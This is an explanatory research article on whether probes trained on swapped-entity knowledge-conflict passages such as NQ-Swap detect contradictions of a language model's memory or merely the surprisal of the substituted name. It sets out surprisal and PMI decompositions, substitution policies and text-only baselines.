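# Entity surprisal as a shortcut for probes trained on knowledge-conflict passages

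## How swapped-entity datasets are built and what probes are trained on them to do

Facts that a large language model learned during training can conflict with facts in its prompt. To study these conflicts, researchers build knowledge-conflict datasets, collections of passages that contradict something the model has learned. They often make these passages by taking a true one and replacing a person, place, date or organisation with another. They also use the passages to train probes, small classifiers trained to detect the contradiction from the model's internal activations. But the model usually assigns the replacement a lower probability than the original, so a probe may be separating the passages by how surprising they are, whether or not it has found anything related to truth.

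*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) gives an example in which the question is whom the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" and is otherwise identical. A model that learned the history in training could answer "Germany" from memory or "Taiwan" from the passage.

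Germany is part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training. Taiwan is contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt. The altered text is called a knowledge-conflict passage because it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Making such a passage by swapping a name is called entity substitution.

Longpre and colleagues' program starts from a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. It uses named-entity recognition to keep only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then picks a replacement under one of several policies, substitutes it for every mention of the original answer in the passage, and treats it as the new correct answer. Applying this procedure to Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, produced the collection that later papers call NQ-Swap. Laraspata, Castellano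 and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, count 4,746 pairs in it.

Longpre and colleagues built their swapped-entity dataset to measure how often a question-answering model gives a memorised answer instead of the one in the passage. They computed the ratio pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ), where pₒ is how often the model gave the original answer and pₛ is how often it gave the substitute. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from below 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. The ratio used only answers given on altered passages, so those passages did not have to be as plausible as the originals. A probe, however, is trained to tell altered passages from originals, and any difference between the two can help it.

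### Surprisal, perplexity and probes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, given the text before it:

s(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9 nats. Names often run over several tokens, and entity surprisal is the sum over all the tokens of one mention. Perplexity describes a whole text. It is the exponential of the average surprisal over the text's n tokens:

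perplexity = exp( [s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ)] / n )

Swapping an entity can greatly raise its surprisal while barely changing the passage's perplexity. Suppose that at one point in a 100-token passage a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "Taiwan" a probability of 0.0002, and that each name is a single token. Replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" raises the entity surprisal from about 0.5 to 8.5 nats. If the surprisal of the other 99 tokens doesn't change, the average surprisal rises by only 0.08 nats and the perplexity by about 8 percent.

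As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe predicts some property of the input from one of these vectors, x. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies x by learned weights W and turns the result into a probability, P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), where σ is the logistic function. Researchers report a probe's accuracy or its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

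### Why people who study truth probes use conflicting passages

A truth probe separates true statements from false ones. If it is trained on isolated facts, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it follows the model's stored knowledge or would follow any claim in the prompt. Passages that contradict the stored knowledge help distinguish these possibilities, because each predicts a different probe output.

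Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied this using a premise followed by a hypothesis. A model might treat the premise as true just because it appears in the prompt, or it might rely on its own degree of belief in the premise. To test this, they changed the premise's label from "correct" to "incorrect". That should change a probe's output for the hypothesis if the probe tracks what the prompt asserts, but not if it tracks the model's prior belief. In four models the probes were generally sensitive to context, but they also responded to context irrelevant to the hypothesis. The premises were picture descriptions and school science, so the result does not transfer directly to passages with swapped names. It does show why "truth probe" is ambiguous once the prompt contains a claim. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly distinguishes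 factual correctness from grounding in a context, since a model that faithfully repeats a false passage gives an answer that is grounded but factually wrong.

The same question arises for label-free methods, which look for a truth-like direction in the activations without true/false labels. The best known, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes an affirmed and a denied version of each statement and trains a probe p on their activations x⁺ and x⁻. As Schouten and colleagues set it out, the training minimises the average of two terms:

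[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The other term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. Neither term refers to truth, so a different feature that reliably takes opposite values on the two versions can satisfy the formula equally well.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods picked up the leaning, which was more salient to the model, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. They did not test swapped passages, but if surprise is a salient feature of those passages, there is no obvious reason a label-free method would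 pick up truth instead.

### A conflict probe in Llama3-8B

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, asked whether a model registers a conflict internally before it answers. Their main experiment used the open model Llama3-8B and NQ-Swap. Each question appeared once with "non-conflict evidence", a passage that supports the memorised answer, and once with "conflict evidence", a passage that contradicts it. They recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. For each layer, they trained a separate logistic regression on these activations to tell the two kinds of evidence apart. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

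The best probes reached about 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about layer 8, peaked at layer 14 and then declined slightly. The trend was the same for Llama2-7B and for two other conflict datasets. Zhao and colleagues concluded that language models have internal mechanisms for identifying conflicts, which show up in the middle layers. They reported no comparison with classifiers given only the text or only the token probabilities.

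The layer profile fits their conclusion, but it would probably look similar for other properties of the passage. The probe is applied at the last position, so the model's attention layers have to carry information about an earlier name there. That takes some depth whether the information concerns a contradiction, an odd phrase or an improbable word.

Laraspata and colleagues repeated the experiment and got about 80 percent at layer 13, so the exact figure depends on details of the set-up. They then tested the trained probes on datasets of hallucinated answers, expecting that a false answer in the prompt would also conflict with the model's memory. AUROC stayed close to 0.5. This counts against the view that the probe detects contradictions of memory in general, but it is not decisive. The new prompts contained only a question and an answer, with no passage, and a probe can easily fail when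 the format changes. Language models had also written many of the false answers, which may well have made the answers fluent and unsurprising.

In a follow-up, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, moved from detecting conflicts to controlling the answer. They trained the same kind of probe on Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B, again with the best results in the middle layers, and introduced a method called SpARE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer one with mostly zero entries, each of which is easier to interpret. SpARE works in three steps:

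1. It sorts the altered passages by whether the model gave the answer from the passage or the one from memory.
2. It selects the autoencoder entries that carry the most information about this choice.
3. While the model answers a new question, it subtracts the features associated with the unwanted source and adds those associated with the wanted one.

On NQ-Swap with Llama3-8B, using SpARE to steer towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 26.6 to 47.5 percent, and steering towards the passage raised the share of answers from the passage from 42.7 to 77.7 percent. The gains vary between models. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested SpARE on NQ-Swap with newer instruction-tuned models and somewhat different scoring. Memorised answers rose from 33.7 to 58.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 46.5 to 49.2 percent in Qwen3-8B.

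Steering also affected the conflict probe. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama3-8B towards its memory at layer 15, the probe immediately became worse at telling the classes apart, and when they steered it towards the passage, the probe improved. They took this to mean that the conflict signal fades or grows. These changes are good evidence that the probe's direction overlaps with something that matters to the answer, but weaker evidence of what the probe detects. SpARE finds features that concern which source the model uses, and it does so by comparing altered passages with each other, not with the original text.

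### Four properties under one label

The Taiwan passage belongs to the class "conflict evidence" and has at least four properties that the Germany passage lacks: a program edited it, it is false, it contradicts the model's memory, and the model assigns it a low probability. These properties mostly occur together in NQ-Swap, but they are distinct. Replacing "Germany" with "the German Empire" would edit the passage but leave it true. A false claim about a village the model has never encountered contradicts nothing in its memory. A true report of a freak result can be very improbable to the model, and a popular misconception can be highly probable despite being false.

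Swapping an entity can also make a passage ungrammatical. In a test by Longpre and colleagues, people judged that the answer fitted grammatically in 98 percent of the original passages, but in only 84 percent of those where it had been replaced with an answer of the same type from the same dataset. A reader can therefore recognise some of the altered passages by their bad English, without knowing any history.

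Whether a passage contradicts memory depends on the model as well as the passage. NQ-Swap uses the same passages for every model, and if a model never learned the original fact, the altered one doesn't contradict its memory. Some other studies take account of what each model has learned. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts made to contradict the answers that each model gives by itself. For example, if a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the prompt names Italy instead. Lou and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, both in the original wording and in four paraphrases. These methods make "contrary to memory" a more accurate description of the class. They don't make the new name more probable, and may make it less so, since a model that gives one name a high probability has little left for others.

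The evidence on improbability in these sources is indirect. Longpre and colleagues found that a model was more confident in its answer to the original example than to the altered one in 74 percent of cases from its training set, and in 64 percent of development questions whose answers did not occur in training. They measured confidence in the answer, not the surprisal of the name in the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts incoherent substitutions, which signal to a model that the text is implausible, with fluent passages that contradict the model's memory without that signal. In an earlier study that it cites, models followed fluent passages of this kind 96 percent of the time. Schouten and colleagues mention a more direct warning for truth probes, an earlier finding that probes for the truth of single statements also correlate with sentence length and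 word frequency.

A probe that responds only to falsehood and a probe that responds only to entity surprisal would both put the Taiwan passage in the conflict class, and they would agree on most of the dataset. The surprisal probe would make mistakes where the original name was unexpected or the replacement happened to fit, but 90 percent accuracy allows for some mistakes. If entity surprisal were normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class, a simple cut-off would reach that accuracy once the two means were about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Whether they are that far apart in NQ-Swap has to be measured, because the accuracy of the probe on the activations does not show it.

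## Why a swapped-in entity is usually less probable

A replacement name can be improbable because it is rare everywhere or because it is the wrong name for this particular sentence. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates the two causes. For an entity e and the text c before it, PMI is the logarithm of how many times more probable the entity becomes once the model has read that text:

PMI(e; c) = ln [ p(e | c) / p(e) ]

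Here p(e) is the probability of the name averaged over all contexts. Rearranging the definition gives the entity surprisal:

−ln p(e | c) = −ln p(e) − PMI(e; c)

The term −ln p(e) is large for rare names, and the PMI is the amount the context subtracts from it. Subtracting the original entity's equation from the replacement's splits the difference in surprisal into a frequency gap, which comes from −ln p(e), and a fit gap, which comes from the PMI.

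In an invented example, the original name has p(e) = 10⁻⁵ and p(e | c) = 0.2, while the replacement has p(e) = 10⁻⁷ and p(e | c) = 10⁻⁶. Their surprisals are 1.6 and 13.8 nats, a gap of 12.2 nats. The replacement is a hundred times rarer, which accounts for ln 100 = 4.6 nats of the gap. The context makes the original 20,000 times more probable (a PMI of 9.9 nats) but the replacement only ten times more probable (2.3 nats), and this difference in PMI accounts for the other 7.6 nats. A replacement as common as the original but with a PMI of 2.3 nats would therefore still be 7.6 nats more surprising.

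### Where the estimate of p(e) comes from

A language model gives p(e | c) directly, but p(e) has to be estimated, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "The soup was seasoned with", followed by either "salt" or "coriander". For the model mGPT, "coriander" is more surprising than "salt" by 5.6 (apparently in bits, each worth 0.69 nats). If p(e) comes from a published list of word frequencies, the frequency gap is 5.5 and the fit gap is close to zero. If it comes from mGPT itself, the frequency gap is 11.9 and the fit gap is −6.3, so "coriander" fits the sentence better than "salt".

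Hopton and colleagues therefore recommend taking both probabilities from the same model. Their basic method is to sample a large amount of text from the model and count how often the word occurs. Names require especially large samples, since one with p(e) = 10⁻⁷ occurs about once in ten million words. They also offer a version of the estimator that varies less for the same number of samples. Low variance matters because of the logarithm. If the estimate of p(e) is noisy but right on average, the estimate of −ln p(e) is too high on average. This error should be larger for rarer names, whose counts vary more relative to their size, so a noisy estimate will tend to exaggerate the frequency gap and understate the fit gap.

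The context c also contains only the words before the name. In the altered sentence about the US declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, the date and the mention of World War I come after the name, so the entity surprisal of "Taiwan" does not reflect the part of the mismatch that depends on them.

### Separating the wording from the stored fact

The fit gap has two sources. The first is the surrounding words, which restrict the names that can follow. The sentence may need a person, a woman, someone French, someone alive in 1850, or a plural noun, and a model gives low probability to a name that doesn't fit, even if it never learned the answer. The second is the fact itself, which the model may have stored. This raises the probability of one particular name among those that fit the sentence. Only this second part of the gap reflects the knowledge that the dataset is meant to test.

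A way to estimate it is to hide the subject of the passage. Let c° be the same text with the subject made unrecognisable, for instance "The capital of that country is" in place of "The capital of Malta is". The PMI then splits into two terms:

PMI(e; c) = ln [ p(e | c°) / p(e) ] + ln [ p(e | c) / p(e | c°) ]

The left-hand term measures how much the wording raises the name's probability, and the right-hand term measures how much knowing the subject adds. In the invented case, suppose the original name has a probability of 0.002 when the subject is hidden, and the replacement has a probability of 0.00001.

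| In nats | Original | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal from frequency alone | 11.5 | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| Taken off by the wording | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Taken off by the subject | 4.6 | −2.3 | 6.9 |
| Entity surprisal | 1.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 |

The number is negative because the subject makes the replacement less probable. In this example, the model's knowledge of the subject accounts for more than half of the total gap, but with other numbers it could account for a small fraction.

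Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, provide a precedent for hiding the subject, although their purpose was to measure how far a claim in the prompt moves a model's answer. For each of 122 relations, such as "capital of", they filled fixed templates with 50 real entities and 50 invented ones of the same class. For example, "Adele" and "Udo König" are both names of people, but the model has nothing stored about the second. Invented names keep the sentence grammatical, which a blank or a placeholder may not. They also carry information, since "Udo König" suggests a German man, so it would be sensible to average over several names.

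The estimate is also flawed because hiding the subject removes loose associations along with the fact. "Sliema", a town in Malta, is a false answer to the question about the capital, but the word "Malta" will still make it more probable. A place unrelated to Malta gets no such boost, and the estimate counts the missing boost as disagreement with the stored fact. Comparing related and unrelated false names would show how much of the subject's effect is mere association. Some passages also identify the fact without their grammatical subject. In the sentence about 1917, the date and "declared war on" might be enough for a model to predict "Germany", so all the identifying details must be hidden.

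The size of this part must also depend on how well the model knows the subject. Du and colleagues studied one model closely and found that a preceding claim changed its answers less when the entity appeared often in the training data. For obscure subjects, the stored fact probably contributes little, so the altered passage differs from the original mainly in frequency and wording.

*Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) maps the surprisal of each word in short factual sentences, and one of its examples shows a gap that comes almost wholly from the subject. When the prompt is only "The capital of Malta is", "Valletta" has a surprisal of 0.16 and "Brasília" has one of 18.1. Both are capital cities, so the wording suits them about equally. Brasília is a much larger city and its name is probably more common in text, in which case frequency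 would favour the false answer. The word "Malta" must therefore account for nearly all of the difference. In this sentence, the improbability of the swapped name is mostly what a conflict dataset sets out to capture, so removing all of it would also remove most of the model's visible disagreement.

Stored knowledge accounts for only part of a swapped-in entity's surprisal, but the total is easily mistaken for that part. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) ranks possible replacements by the probability of their first token in the same position, on the assumption that the bottom quarter will create a stronger knowledge conflict than the top group. But a name can rank in the bottom quarter because it is rare or the wrong kind of name, without contradicting the fact any more than the others do. The paper also counts an entity as part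 of a model's stored knowledge if the model gives it a high enough probability in the summary when the source document is empty. This comes closer to measuring stored knowledge because the model has to supply the name from memory, but a common name that suits the sentence could still pass.

### What each kind of substitution changes

Longpre and colleagues offer four policies for choosing the replacement. The examples below alter a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. For the last column, the researchers themselves judged whether the new name was grammatical in 80 to 100 examples per policy.

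| Policy | Replacement | Frequency | Wording | Stored fact | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Simon Peter | Usually a rarer form | Mostly intact | Intact | 86% |
| Same type, from the dataset | Mary Quant | Varies by pair | Only the type is kept | Broken | 84% |
| Type swap | The United Nations | Varies by pair | Broken | Broken | 16% |
| By popularity | John Wayne | Set by the researcher | Only the type is kept | Broken | 98% |

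An alias is another name for the same entity, taken from the knowledge base Wikidata. The passage stays true, so any drop in probability comes from the form of the name. The model may well have read many times that Saint Peter guards the gates and hardly ever that "Petrus" does. If so, the hidden-subject estimate would indicate some disagreement with a stored fact where there is none. Alias swaps also affect question answering. On questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, at least 15 percent of its answers after an alias swap matched neither form of the name. But when Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these answers, they found that 40 percent were versions of the original answer that their strict scoring had rejected. The automatic linking to Wikidata also makes mistakes. One of their example passages describes "The His Airness River", evidently because the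 program took Jordan for the basketball player.

Fit accounts for the largest share of the gap when the replacement is of the same type and from the same dataset. Originals and replacements then come from one pool of answers, so a rare name replaces a common one about as often as the reverse, and the frequency gaps should largely cancel over the whole dataset. They may not cancel exactly, because Longpre and colleagues define the pool as a set of distinct answers. An answer shared by many questions appears in it only once, which would make the replacements a little rarer on average. If this reasoning is right, the average gap in such a dataset is mainly a fit gap, and choosing equally common names would narrow the spread between pairs more than it lowered the average. Individual pairs can still differ by many nats in either direction.

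A substitute of the same type may still fit the passage poorly. Longpre and colleagues distinguish only five types, so two names can share a type and have little else in common. Mary Quant, a twentieth-century fashion designer, and Saint Peter both count as people. One altered passage reads "There are 1000 sq metres farmers" where the original had 3.2 million. *Why So Gullible?* (2023), which builds altered documents in the same way, explicitly samples within a type to avoid shortcuts, and gives the example of replacing Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. Those two also share a sex, nationality, profession and period, but the sampling rule requires only a matching type, so it would also allow Mary Quant as the replacement.

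Type swaps, which replace an answer with one of a different kind, show how strongly a model can react to wording alone. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in the passage with a name, the model gave the memorised answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its training set. Replacing one kind of name with another had much less effect. The model seems to reject replacements that make the sentence nonsensical, so these passages are a poor test of whether it would detect a plausible falsehood.

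Of the four policies, only the popularity policy deliberately changes how frequent the entity is. It draws an entity of the same type from Wikidata within a chosen range of monthly Wikipedia page views. Longpre and colleagues tested it on questions about people, dividing the replacements into five groups by popularity. The model gave more popular replacements as the answer more often when the question's answer had appeared in training; popularity mattered less for other questions. Page views only approximate p(e), since a film star's page may get more views than the star's mentions in text would suggest. If most of these replacements were people, that could explain the high grammar score, because people's names are easier to exchange than dates or quantities.

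### Later mentions of the same name

The gap in probability is largest where the new name first appears. Longpre and colleagues' program replaces every mention of the answer, so by the second mention the new name is already in the context. Language models assign higher probability to words that appeared recently in the context. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment and demonstrates it with prompts like "Greece is located in". Putting "Japan is in Asia" before that prompt raises the model's score for "Asia" as the next word. A single token picked at random, such as "Promotion", also gets a higher score if it comes before the prompt, and neither grammar nor fact can explain that increase.

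*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as a change in log probability, where w is a token that occurs in the context c, q is the query and π is the model's probability:

Δ ln π(w | c, q) = ln π(w | c, q) − ln π(w | q)

The hypothesis is that this difference is positive on average for every token in the context. A likely reason is that words tend to recur in real text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that in 1,024-token windows of an English Wikipedia corpus of more than 5.7 billion tokens, the more often a word had already occurred, the more likely it was to occur again. A model that predicts such text well therefore has to assign higher probability to words that have already occurred.

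In a swapped passage, a later mention therefore has a high PMI whichever name it is, because its context already includes that name. Suppose the invented replacement above occurs four times, with a gap of 12.2 nats at the first mention and 0.5 at each of the others. The average gap per mention is then only 3.4 nats, so anyone measuring the gap should report the first mention separately.

However, the swap can also make unedited words after the first mention less probable. A program that replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" will normally leave "German" unchanged, and a sentence about German submarines is odd in a passage where the enemy is Taiwan.

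The maps by Shi and colleagues show that a single false sentence can lower the probability a model assigns to the true answer. After the premise "The capital of Malta is Brasília", the surprisal of "Valletta" in a second sentence about the capital rises from 0.16 to 2.5. If the two sentences are joined as "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore the capital of Malta is", it rises to 12.8. The maps do not include a second mention of "Brasília", and its new surprisal cannot be inferred from the figures for "Valletta".

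Another example from Shi and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition. After the premise "John is not in the kitchen", a Llama model still gives "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal as John's location, even in the "Since … therefore" frame. They attribute this to poor handling of negation, but a tendency to repeat recent words would produce the same result.

Repetition also complicates their main finding, that surprisal is higher when a sentence contradicts the one before it. In the pairs they built from Wikidata, the true sentence repeats its premise word for word, while the false one introduces a new name. Surprisal separated the two with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1 in all four models, but some of that separation must come from copying. Copying can't explain all of it, because a surprisal threshold also reached high accuracy on facts about capitals when the model saw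 no premise.

### Random and consistent substitution in training

The stored-fact part of the gap depends on what the training text contained, and there too a true answer can win for reasons that have little to do with its being true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this by training small models from scratch on partly falsified text. One of the experiments used 20,000 paragraphs of English Wikipedia and altered them in two ways:

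- Under random substitution, every entity gave way to a random one of the same type.
- Under consistent substitution, one fixed mapping applied throughout, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on text that was half true and half altered, then tested them on 2,000 new paragraphs, each in a true and an altered version. The models assigned the true version a higher probability per token in 69.5 to 71.5 percent of pairs when substitution was random, and in 45.9 to 48.7 percent when it was consistent.

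Krestnikov argues that 50 percent is the wrong benchmark for random substitution, so scoring above it does not show that models prefer the truth when the falsehoods are uncoordinated. Suppose that half the training passages give Valletta as the capital of Malta, and the other half name one of 1,000 other cities at random. A model that merely reproduces these proportions gives Valletta a probability of 0.5 and each of the other cities 0.0005. The true passage's log probability is then 6.9 nats higher than that of any single false one, although the model assigns exactly half of its probability to falsehoods. Krestnikov calls such a model "frequency-matching", where frequency means how often each completion occurred in training, not how common a name is in general.

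The altered Wikipedia paragraphs had a median of eight entities. If each entity could be replaced by any of 2,800 others, roughly the size of the smaller pools in the study, one paragraph would have about 4 × 10²⁷ false versions. A frequency-matching model would assign the true version a higher probability in nearly every comparison, so the benchmark is close to 100 percent, and scores around 70 percent are not evidence of a preference for truth. Under consistent substitution, each paragraph has one false version, the true and false versions are equally probable, and the benchmark is 50 percent. The measured scores are slightly below that. The false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and too few pairs had equal length for Krestnikov to rule out an effect of length.

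Experiments on math problems for which every wrong answer the corpus could contain can be listed show how much comparing pairs can mislead. When each type of problem had a single wrong rule, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 47 percent of pairs. With two wrong rules, chosen at random for each problem, the figure rose to 79 percent. Yet the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all possible wrong answers together, barely changed (47.9 and 47.8 percent). An earlier version of the paper treated the increase in pair accuracy as central evidence for its theory, a claim Krestnikov now withdraws. The largest model in this series did show a modest preference for correct answers over random errors, with a share of 59 percent compared with a pair accuracy of 87 percent. When a single wrong rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions instead of half,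 small models preferred the wrong answer in 72 percent of pairs.

These models are tiny, and ordinary language models do not learn from text that is half falsified, but a random replacement in a knowledge-conflict dataset resembles one of the thousand wrong cities. The true name has appeared with its subject many times, while the replacement is just one of many names that share the remaining probability. The original will therefore usually be more probable, even if the model gives it a fairly low probability. Applying one consistent mapping to the whole dataset would not solve the problem for a model that is already trained. Its training text did not call France "Japan", so the first "Japan" in each passage would be as surprising as any other wrong country.

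## Checking what a classifier can learn from the text alone

High probe accuracy is evidence about a language model only if the labels are harder to predict without that model. A text-only baseline checks this with a classifier that receives the words of a passage but neither the activations nor the token probabilities of the model under study. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that always guesses the most common label and one trained on the text of the prompt. The paper reports the gap between the probe's peak accuracy across layers and the stronger baseline in percentage points. Peak accuracy slightly overstates the probe's performance because the highest score among many layers is partly due to chance, so it is safer to choose the layer on separate validation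 data.

In a balanced dataset of swapped passages, always guessing one label gives 50 percent accuracy, so the comparison depends on how good the text classifier is. The table lists the baselines roughly from weakest to strongest. The last row is a control on the probe itself and uses activations from an untrained model.

| Baseline | Input | What a score near chance rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Entity name alone | The name in the answer's place | Names that mark a class by themselves |
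| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Weighted word counts | Any single word or short phrase that marks a class |
| Passage without its question | The passage only | Traces of editing that show whatever the question is |
| Fine-tuned small encoder | The full text, in order | Most cues in grammar, wording and coherence |
| Same probe, untrained model | Activations from random weights | A probe that needs only the identity of the words |

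### Names that give away the label

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages, each in an original and an altered version. "France" is the original answer in 50 of them, and the program draws replacements evenly from a list of 500 names, so it uses each name as a replacement about twice. The rule "France means unedited" is then right in about 50 of 52 cases, or 96 percent, without using the rest of the passage.

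Together, leaks like this can raise a classifier's accuracy well above chance. Suppose that ten names are as common as France, with 50 passages each, and that the other 490 share the remaining 500 passages. A classifier that labels passages with those ten names as unedited and all others as edited will correctly label 500 originals and 980 replacements, or 74 percent of the 2,000 versions. Longpre and colleagues' pool of distinct answers would create the same kind of leak wherever a few answers are much more common than the rest. Drawing replacements in proportion to how often each name occurs as an original answer removes most of the leak, because the program then inserts "France" about 50 times too.

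Matching entity types does not solve this problem, because a program that replaces countries only with countries can still remove "France" far more often than it inserts it. *Why So Gullible?* uses its same-type rule partly to make altered passages harder to detect, and the rule does stop a classifier from identifying them by finding dates where people should be.

### Which passages and names to keep apart

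All versions of a passage have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a classifier may be trained on the passage about Germany, labelled "unedited", and tested on the one about Taiwan. A classifier flexible enough to memorise passages can then label the Taiwan passage "edited" because it matches a memorised passage except for the name. A word-count classifier will tend to label it "unedited", because it shares nearly all its words with the Germany passage. The leak can therefore raise one classifier's accuracy and lower another's, which makes the comparison between them meaningless.

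The same applies to different passages that answer one question. Zhao and colleagues kept training and test questions separate. A classifier given only the question is an easy way to check the split. If every test question occurs once in each class, the classifier must score exactly 50 percent, and any other score means there is an error.

Training and test data can share names even when their questions are different. Zhao and colleagues describe no rule for names, so "France" could be the answer to one question in the training data and to another in the test data, and a probe could benefit from the leak described above. To prevent this, one can first divide the names between training and test, then put each passage on the same side as its original answer and draw the replacement from that side. Memorising names then does not help the probe on the test data. Original and replacement names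 may still differ in general ways, such as length, spelling or rarity, so the name-only baseline is worth running again after the split. Short sequences of characters are a better input for this baseline than whole names, because they also occur in new names. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses sequences of three to five characters for its text baseline, although it applies them to whole scenarios.

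Data-dependent preprocessing, such as computing word weights or scaling activations, should also use only the training portion. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* follows this rule. It also projects the activations onto their 16 main directions, because a logistic regression on all 2,048 features would badly overfit with 784 items.

### What word counts can and cannot detect

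TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. In its basic form, the weight of word w in text d is

tfidf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln( N / df(w) )

where tf is the number of times w occurs in d, N is the number of texts, and df is the number of texts that contain w. Logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each word and adds up the results. Many versions also count pairs of neighbouring words.

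For some properties, a classifier trained on the text alone comes close to a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied this method to responses that flatter or agree with the user. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 below it for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreak attempts, which have a distinctive vocabulary. But on sentiment, a classifier based on activations reached 0.97, 13 points above word counts. The same paper shows that a text baseline needs enough training data for a fair comparison. On toxicity, TF-IDF scored 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled texts but 0.84 with 500.

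The gap between a probe and a baseline also depends on the test set. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports on probes trained to predict which capabilities a query requires from a language model. On the main test set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified 94 percent of the queries correctly, compared with 83 to 86 percent for three text baselines. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60 percent and the baselines to between 36 and 39. The probe's 34-point drop shows that a probe can beat a text baseline and still depend on the text. An equivalent test for swapped passages would use cases where the names suggest the wrong label, such as altered passages in which "France" is the replacement.

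Swapped passages also have a peculiarity that makes word counts less informative than elsewhere. The two versions of a passage contain the same words except for the name, and logistic regression adds up one contribution per word. If R stands for everything that the shared words contribute, and β for the contribution of a name, the scores are

original: R + β(Germany)

altered: R + β(Taiwan)

R cancels when we compare the two versions, so which one scores higher depends only on the two names, apart from small effects of neighbouring word pairs and adjustments for text length. The word-count baseline is therefore little more than the name-only baseline with extra noise. It cannot represent whether a name suits its surroundings, because that depends on the name and the surroundings together.

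Suppose one passage gives Valletta as the capital of Malta, another gives Brasília as the capital of Brazil, and the altered versions swap the two cities. If "Valletta" has the higher coefficient, the classifier ranks the original above the altered version for Malta but below it for Brazil. Whatever the coefficients, it gets one pair right and the other wrong. Surprisal can distinguish the original from the altered version in both pairs, as Shi and colleagues' figures for the Maltese sentence suggest. A text baseline can therefore perform at chance even when surprisal provides an almost perfect shortcut.

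### Classifiers that read the whole passage

A replacement can clash with details that the program left unchanged. In one passage from *Why So Gullible?*, Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond. After the swap, the founder is Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found such mismatches in 27.5 percent of the swapped passages. Broken grammar is another cue, and Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, note that it alone may make question-answering models perform worse.

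Detecting such a clash doesn't require the question or any knowledge of lingerie companies. A classifier given only the passage can test for it, provided the classifier can combine words from different places, which logistic regression on word counts can't do. Running the same classifier with and without the question shows how much the question adds. If it adds nothing, the classifier's performance doesn't depend on identifying which claim in the passage is the answer.

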